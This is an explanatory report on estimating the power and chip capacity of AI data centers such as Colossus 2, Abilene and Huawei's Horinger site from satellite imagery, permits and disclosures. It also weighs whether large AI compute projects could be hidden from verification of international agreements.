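The best check on an estimate is a second one based on different evidence. Epoch AI used reported power capacities and its cooling and chip models to make six estimates for an Abilene building. They range from 139 to 190 MW, or from 1.1 to 1.5 GW for a campus of eight buildings. Epoch AI chose 147 MW per building, near the low end. Oracle's statement to investors supports this figure, since 103 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 comes to 144 MW.

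Misidentifying the cooling equipment caused a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers applied their cooling tower model to rows of large fans and got 1.5 GW. They considered this unrealistic for a building of that size, though they might have found an estimate that was 50 percent too high plausible enough to publish. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. Epoch AI now estimates that the site's one working building has 369 MW of IT power, which even with overheads is less than a third of the first result.

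The model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. For these sites, Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence, such as permits or the number of chips Amazon says it has installed. The buildings are still easy to find because Amazon reuses the same design, which is how the researchers recognized the ones in Mississippi.

Photographs from drones or airplanes might help with buildings like these. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to enforce international agreements on AI, notes that aircraft can photograph a building at an angle and capture details only centimeters across. But a foreign government would need either permission to fly them or a way to fly them secretly.

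### Permits, power records and company statements

Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit documents give at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site in a power failure, in which case the generators' combined capacity is a good guide to the site's peak power. This estimate works less well for the largest AI campuses, which increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run the whole site.

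Gas turbines also require an air permit. Applications can include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Unlike satellite images, they can therefore show the intended size of a campus before builders clear the land.

Researchers also use records unrelated to pollution. Epoch AI used a tax agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight data center and a 2024 list of large new electricity users from MISO, a grid operator. Crusoe's report for 2024 gave Abilene's power capacity and number of chips, and Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus sites.

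Utility records would be more direct evidence if an outsider could get them. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a data center's load is high and almost flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day than at others. TVA could see the same steady load at Clinton. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that a government looking for undeclared data centers abroad could obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with devices.

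Permits describe plans, which companies often change, so researchers check them against images. In March 2026, for example, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent generators, with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW, at the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. Two months later, Cleanview used satellite images to count an estimated 59 turbines there, with about 1.3 GW of capacity. None of these was among the 41 permitted generators, which had not yet arrived. The company was still using mobile and semi-permanent units.

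The availability of such records varies between American counties and even more between countries. Without them, researchers have little idea how much a campus will grow until builders clear more ground.

### Signs that a site is running

A building can look finished from above while workers are still installing chips, so researchers look for movement. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each color, leaving a colored "ghost" around the fan. Water vapor above a cooling tower is another sign. Parked cars are weaker evidence because they show only that people are there.

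A moving fan shows that a cooling unit is on, but analysts cannot measure the fan's speed in an ordinary satellite image. The fans therefore don't show whether the computers are using half the site's capacity or all of it.

Thermal images, which record heat instead of sunlight, may eventually narrow this gap. Epoch AI already uses some taken by drones to determine when a site starts operating. Thermal satellite images could show warm roofs, chillers and substations. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a working data center may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly.

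The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026. Its images have pixels as small as 3.5 meters across, small enough to distinguish individual buildings. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* tells investors that such images can show a site going live days or weeks before the owner announces it, or show that only one building is drawing power on a campus the owner calls operational. SatVu sells the images, so these claims are best read as a sales pitch. The company also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared much as it blocks visible light.

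DataCentreNews UK reports that the company hopes to operate enough satellites to photograph a site up to 20 times a day. A single image shows a site's heat at only one moment, but images that frequent would let analysts follow changes from hour to hour.

### Colossus 2 in early 2026

In January 2026, Elon Musk's xAI was advertising Colossus 2 as the first AI site to use 1 GW, with 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI disputed this in a January 19 post, saying the site lacked the cooling to run that many chips at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach 1 GW until May. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) quotes the post and puts the cooling capacity at 350 MW.

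The disagreement was too large for errors in the cooling model to explain. According to SpaceX, the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 need about 239 MW of IT power, or 2.2 kW each. At that rate, the advertised 550,000 chips would need about 1,200 MW, and the estimated 350 MW of cooling could support at most 160,000 of them. Even with twice that cooling, more than 200,000 of the advertised chips could not have run at full power.

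Epoch AI keeps a dated record of the site. The facility figures below assume its standard peak PUE of 1.4.

| Date of image | What it showed | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, turbines not fully connected | Not yet running | Not yet running |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 | 335 |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of air-cooled condensers almost complete | 239 | 335 |
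| April 6, 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 | 690 |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 | 1,320 |

Epoch AI's figure of 239 MW for January is compatible with 350 MW of cooling, because the cooling machines must remove more heat than the computers produce and some of the new machines were not finished.

Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power between the April and June images, which fits the forecast of May. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast that the site would reach 1 GW in February, which was too optimistic.

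Other evidence supports Epoch AI's chiller count. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reported 119 chillers on August 22, 2025, two fewer than Epoch AI counted 17 days later. Both groups concluded that the chillers could support about 200 MW, which is 16 percent below the 239 MW derived from SpaceX's figures and within the model's usual range of error.

Epoch AI compared three power figures for June. SpaceX's S-1 described groups of chips that add up to at least 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW with other computing equipment. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines about 900 MW. The S-1 described the last group of chips as a planned expansion, so it could not show when those chips would start running. Epoch AI was confident from the images that the expansion was complete by mid-June.

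The projection of 1,531 MW of IT power for early 2027 is less certain, because the cooling arrays Epoch AI expects by then would provide only about 1,390 MW. SpaceXAI would also need mobile coolers.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Researchers have far fewer company statements and permits to work with in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relies mainly on satellite images to measure a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, and the builders demolished villages to make room for them.

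The buildings differ mainly in their cooling. Those in the West and South zones have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. In the North zone, one roof had three towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Nothing changed there for at least six months, so Huawei was probably not about to add more cooling. Because AI servers give off so much heat in a small space, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

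Four buildings with dense cooling remained, two in the West zone and two in the South, and the cooling model estimated their total IT power at 286 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists only 170 MW in operation because one of the four buildings was not yet running and Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use, the rate reported for data centers in the area. Multiplying 286 MW by 0.76 gives 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens in December.

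Epoch AI dated the buildings' openings from small visual clues. It counted the first building as operating in June 2025, when colored ghosts in the images suggested that some of its fans were turning. In March 2026 vapor was rising from that building's towers, but a second building had no vapor and still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. For the building that had not opened, Epoch AI took the September completion date from a local government notice and added three months for installing the servers.

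The images did not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Even the top of that range is 13 percent of the computing capacity that Colossus 2 had in June, so Horinger does not rival the largest American site despite the fourfold uncertainty. That uncertainty is too large, however, to rank Horinger reliably among Chinese sites.

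### Ajman and Colossus 1

The Federation of American Scientists used images to check companies' public statements. Its study covers a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus 1 in Memphis. The author had helped analyze images for Epoch AI, so the study demonstrates similar methods more than it independently tests them.

Khazna, a large data center builder in the region, announced the Ajman project on October 15, 2024. The company planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed ground, which supports the company's statement that work had begun.

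A later announcement was much less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Builders are unlikely to have put up the whole frame in the 18 days between the April image and the announcement, because images from May and June still show them working on the foundations.

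Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April it said it would complete an initial phase in December 2026, a much more realistic date according to the study.

Photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where the company had permission for 15 temporary ones. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

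The study also estimated the capacity of a substation from its size. Memphis's utility had published an annotated image showing one substation with 8 MW and the site of another with 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the study assumed it would have a similar capacity. This was a good guess, since the utility's plans called for another 150 MW, but estimating the capacity would have been much harder without the utility's labels.

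Estimates of the site's total power, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. According to the study, this agrees with the 300 MW the company had requested from the grid. But such a wide range would also agree with a site almost twice that size.

### Heim and Pilz's doubts

Late in 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. In their view, an analyst could not easily tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power the site uses.

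The Federation of American Scientists replied that their assessment was conservative. It accepted that satellite images cannot show chips, but argued that they are valuable for checking construction progress, confirming what equipment a company has installed and roughly estimating capacity. It also suggested that photographs taken during construction might show where the racks will stand, which would help estimate how many there will be.

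Epoch AI's record since then supports the reply on power capacity. Its estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to contradict a company that claims three times the estimated capacity, as at Colossus 2. But Heim and Pilz were referring to power consumption, which is still difficult to measure. Analysts can count a site's machines to estimate how much power it could use, but they have to assume how much of that it does use.

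The Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI disagree less about finding unknown sites. The Federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centers, and Epoch AI usually starts its search from a news report or document. Images are most useful for checking a claim about a known location.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others, though it suggests that cooling may help distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. At Horinger, cooling was also the main difference between the buildings likely to hold AI chips and the others, which is some reason for more optimism. But Cottier and Bye also had Huawei documents describing servers for large AI models. Without those documents, the dense cooling would have shown only that the buildings used a lot of power.

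### Chips, tenants and workloads

Epoch AI cannot see the chips at any campus, so when a company does not disclose them it infers the type from the owner and the opening date. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for instance, it assumes Nvidia's B200. It can then estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other IT equipment)

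Dividing an Abilene building's 103 MW by 1.2 kW per chip and an overhead factor of 1.74 gives about 49,000 chips, close to the roughly 50,000 there. The calculation works because the type of chip is known. A 100 MW building would have about 118,000 H100-equivalents with the mix of chips at Colossus 2 but 48,000 with the mix at Horinger, and the two buildings could look the same from above.

Customs records could provide better information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that governments use them to track shipments of important components. The records would help most with imported chips and less with Huawei's chips in China.

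The tenant is often secret too, and outsiders may not know each customer's share of a site. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips. A change of tenant may not be visible from outside either, since nothing outside the building had to change when Anthropic took over the computing capacity at Colossus 1.

Images also don't show what the computers are working on. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes SatVu's own example of a thermal image, which shows a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. The mine's computers also turn large amounts of electricity into heat, but they aren't used for AI.

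Training and serving are even harder to tell apart because they can use the same chips in the same building. A detailed power record might help a little, since user demand rises and falls during the day while a training run can continue steadily. But an operator could fill the quiet hours with training and keep the load almost flat.

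## Does size rule out secrecy?

In November 2025 Epoch AI argued that the Manhattan Project is a poor analogy for AI development, because a project on the scale of a gigawatt campus is much harder to keep secret. Such a campus takes thousands of people from several organizations to build, too many to vet easily, and its outdoor cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

Epoch AI's own database supports the claim. It launched that month with 13 American sites, and a year later it was tracking 99, including some in China. But most owners had announced their sites because they wanted customers and investors to know about them, so the database provides little evidence about how well a government could hide a campus if it tried.

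### More workers, fewer observers

The number of workers cannot explain why secrecy would be harder today. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 42 times as many people as Abilene had on site in July 2025, and they too worked for many different firms. Outdoor equipment is not new either, since K-25 had cooling towers and Hanford had open basins of warm water.

The biggest change is that anyone can now buy a satellite image or search online for a developer's permit applications, whereas no enemy aircraft ever photographed K-25 from above. In 1943 the Office of Censorship could get a newspaper column about Hanford withdrawn, which would be almost impossible with an online article.

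Private researchers have used satellite images to find sites that governments wanted to keep secret. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China, according to Good Authority. The researchers used commercial images and had no security clearances.

People still leak information too. Citing people familiar with the plan, TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. The target for the whole project is about a gigawatt. The sources said DeepSeek would use the chips to serve its users and had no current plans to train models on them. If they are right, reporters learned the site's purpose before it opened, which they could not have done from satellite images.

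### K-25 and Hanford from orbit

A modern satellite would have revealed both wartime sites during construction. K-25's main building would fill about 1,780 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, four times as many as one of Abilene's buildings. At Hanford, new roads and a camp for 51,000 people appeared on what had been mostly farms and grazing land.

Satellites can also show whether such plants are running. *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) looks for ways to check a country's claim that it has shut its plants down. It uses declassified pictures from Corona, an early American spy satellite program, to show that commercial satellites with one-meter pixels could detect vapor from large cooling towers. Thermal images from Landsat-5 could show the warm roofs of diffusion plants, and other researchers had already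 used them to find warm reactor water in lakes and rivers.

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested the idea on Portsmouth, the postwar diffusion plant in Ohio. Bernstein found about 200 Landsat-5 images from 1988 to 1998, of which 50 were usable, and analyzed two. The plant's three main buildings stood out in both. Bernstein calculated that heat from the machinery would keep the roofs at least 5°C warmer than the outside air, and usually 10 to 15°C warmer.

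One building looked cooler than the others in the 1994 image. It had once done the final enrichment to about 90 percent uranium-235, but Portsmouth stopped making bomb-grade uranium in 1992, and the operator had since shut down most of the building's stages. The cooler roof therefore reflected a change in the plant's purpose, but only someone who knew what each building did could have recognized this. Even then, Bernstein thought the data were too uncertain to prove that the method could detect the shutdown of a single building.

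K-25 would have been harder to see with Landsat-5, whose thermal pixels are 120 meters wide. Each arm of the main building was about 750 by 120 meters, close to the size of a Chinese diffusion plant that Bernstein considered barely visible. HotSat-2 would solve that problem because its pixels are much smaller. About 14,500 of them would cover K-25's roof.

K-25's roof was probably cooler than Portsmouth's. In August 1945 K-25 drew about 450 watts per square meter of building, while Portsmouth's three buildings would have averaged about 2,700 if the plant drew 1 GW.

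At Hanford, the Columbia would have hidden most of the heat from satellites. The piles warmed the fully mixed river by about 0.05°C on average, and Landsat-5 could not detect differences smaller than about 0.5 to 1°C. The retention basins would have been much easier to spot because they held water at around 40°C. If a basin was 10 to 20 feet deep, it would cover several hundred of HotSat-2's pixels.

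An analyst today would probably recognize Hanford as a plutonium site, because three similar groups of buildings stood miles apart along the river, each releasing more heat than its fuel and electricity could produce. But analysts now have decades of reactor photographs to compare it with, whereas in 1944 there were no other plants like it. K-25 would have been harder to identify, because many industries might put a huge building beside a coal-fired power station.

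Newer enrichment plants are much less conspicuous. According to Bernstein, gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning the gas fast, need about a tenth of the power and roof area of a diffusion plant with the same capacity. At those ratios, a centrifuge plant could have replaced K-25 in August 1945 with about 8 MW of power and 4.4 acres of roof, and Landsat-5 would have had little chance of detecting it.

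### Other sites that use power around the clock

There are so many data centers that finding one does not reveal an AI project. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The estimate is probably too low because it missed some company-owned and Chinese sites.

Power records have the same limitation, because aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centers even more closely, because they too are buildings full of computers, which their operators use to compete for new coins by solving mathematical puzzles.

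In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 of these mines. It could find the maximum power use of only 101, which came to 10,275 MW, or an average of about 102 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten give 10,275 MW as the total for all 137, but that figure leaves out 36 mines, so the true total was probably higher.

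EIA wrote that it had difficulty identifying cryptocurrency mines among millions of electricity customers, partly because owners can quickly move their machines to places with cheaper power. It planned a mandatory survey but later discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking as an option for the federal government. So the government had an incomplete list of sites that averaged half the power the Army set aside for Y-12. This is limited evidence that large sites can stay secret, because EIA worked mostly from company reports, news articles and letters to Congress, and a search of satellite images might have found many more.

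Three industries have used the same site in Rockdale, Texas. Alcoa had an aluminum smelter there. Two cryptocurrency mines followed, each of which could need up to 500 MW, according to EIA. One mining company, Riot Platforms, has since bought 200 acres at the site and leased space to the chipmaker AMD, as reported in Connect CRE's *Riot Signs AMD to Enormous Lease Agreement at Former Alcoa Plant Site*.

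Riot has also leased 191 MW of IT capacity at Rockdale to an AI company. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* gives the lease's value and end date but describes the tenant only as a "leading frontier AI lab". The tenant will probably need new cooling equipment. A satellite could photograph that equipment, but the pictures would not show which company the tenant is.

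### How small a site can be before it blends in

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power (MW) | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Rare on such a small building |
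| 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 | Packaged air-conditioning units | Found on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW site stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, or half an acre. Forty-three percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. At 1 MW, owners usually choose air-cooled chillers, which are ordinary equipment for a building that size.

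The 10 MW threshold comes from a test of a program the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The notes on one of the smallest described it as a small university cluster.

Four misses are too few to locate the threshold precisely. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. The test also measured only how many real data centers the program found, not how many other buildings it would wrongly flag. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, about as many as there are data centers above 10 MW in the world.

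Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They take it as evidence that detection is possible at 10 MW, and they think intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The Federation of American Scientists more cautiously focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings and lack distinctive features.

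Even the cautious figure of 10 MW is far below the power of the facilities in this comparison. A 1 GW campus has 100 times as much, and Y-12's 200 MW supply was 20 times as large. Of Clinton's major parts, only Clinton Laboratories, at 1 MW, was clearly below the threshold.

Deliberate concealment would make detection less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then confidently rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. At their rate of about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a site with 100,000 would need about 100 MW, roughly what Y-12 drew on average during the war. A 1 GW campus would need ten times as much, so Epoch AI's argument remains strong for sites of that size. But Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not study concealment in depth.

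### Dividing the computing among smaller sites

An AI project can split its chips among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run on 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 data centers. Each would have 5,000 chips and need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is between the 3.2 MW site that Clymer's program missed and the 10 MW threshold, a range in which the test provides no evidence either way.

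Together, the 20 sites would have about as much computing capacity as the cluster that trained Grok 4 in 2025. Matching Colossus 2, which has roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would take about 300 such sites. Each site would be less conspicuous than a large campus, but the owner would have to supply and staff all of them without anyone revealing the project.

Distance also makes training harder, partly because more connections can fail. Google nevertheless trained an early version of its Gemini model across several data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that training across sites will improve and argues that a government determined to break an agreement could accept a 30 percent higher cost. Companies have less reason to accept that cost. In 2025 Epoch AI expected them to keep most training at single sites for at least two years, because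 the largest campuses were growing fast enough to accommodate it.

Better algorithms and chips also reduce the power needed to reach a given level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, and Epoch AI finds that chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Together, these trends would reduce the power needed by a factor of about 4.2 a year. If they continued, a model that now takes 1 GW to train would take 10 MW in a little over three years. The most capable models would probably still need very large sites then, because their developers would benefit from the same improvements. A secret project would therefore find it much easier to reproduce an older model than to match the latest ones.

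For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. However, companies have already sold millions of chips without such a system.

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At a kilowatt each, those chips would need about 1 GW. Sales records alone therefore cannot rule out a hidden campus as large as Abilene, but a satellite would probably find it if the chips were all in one place.
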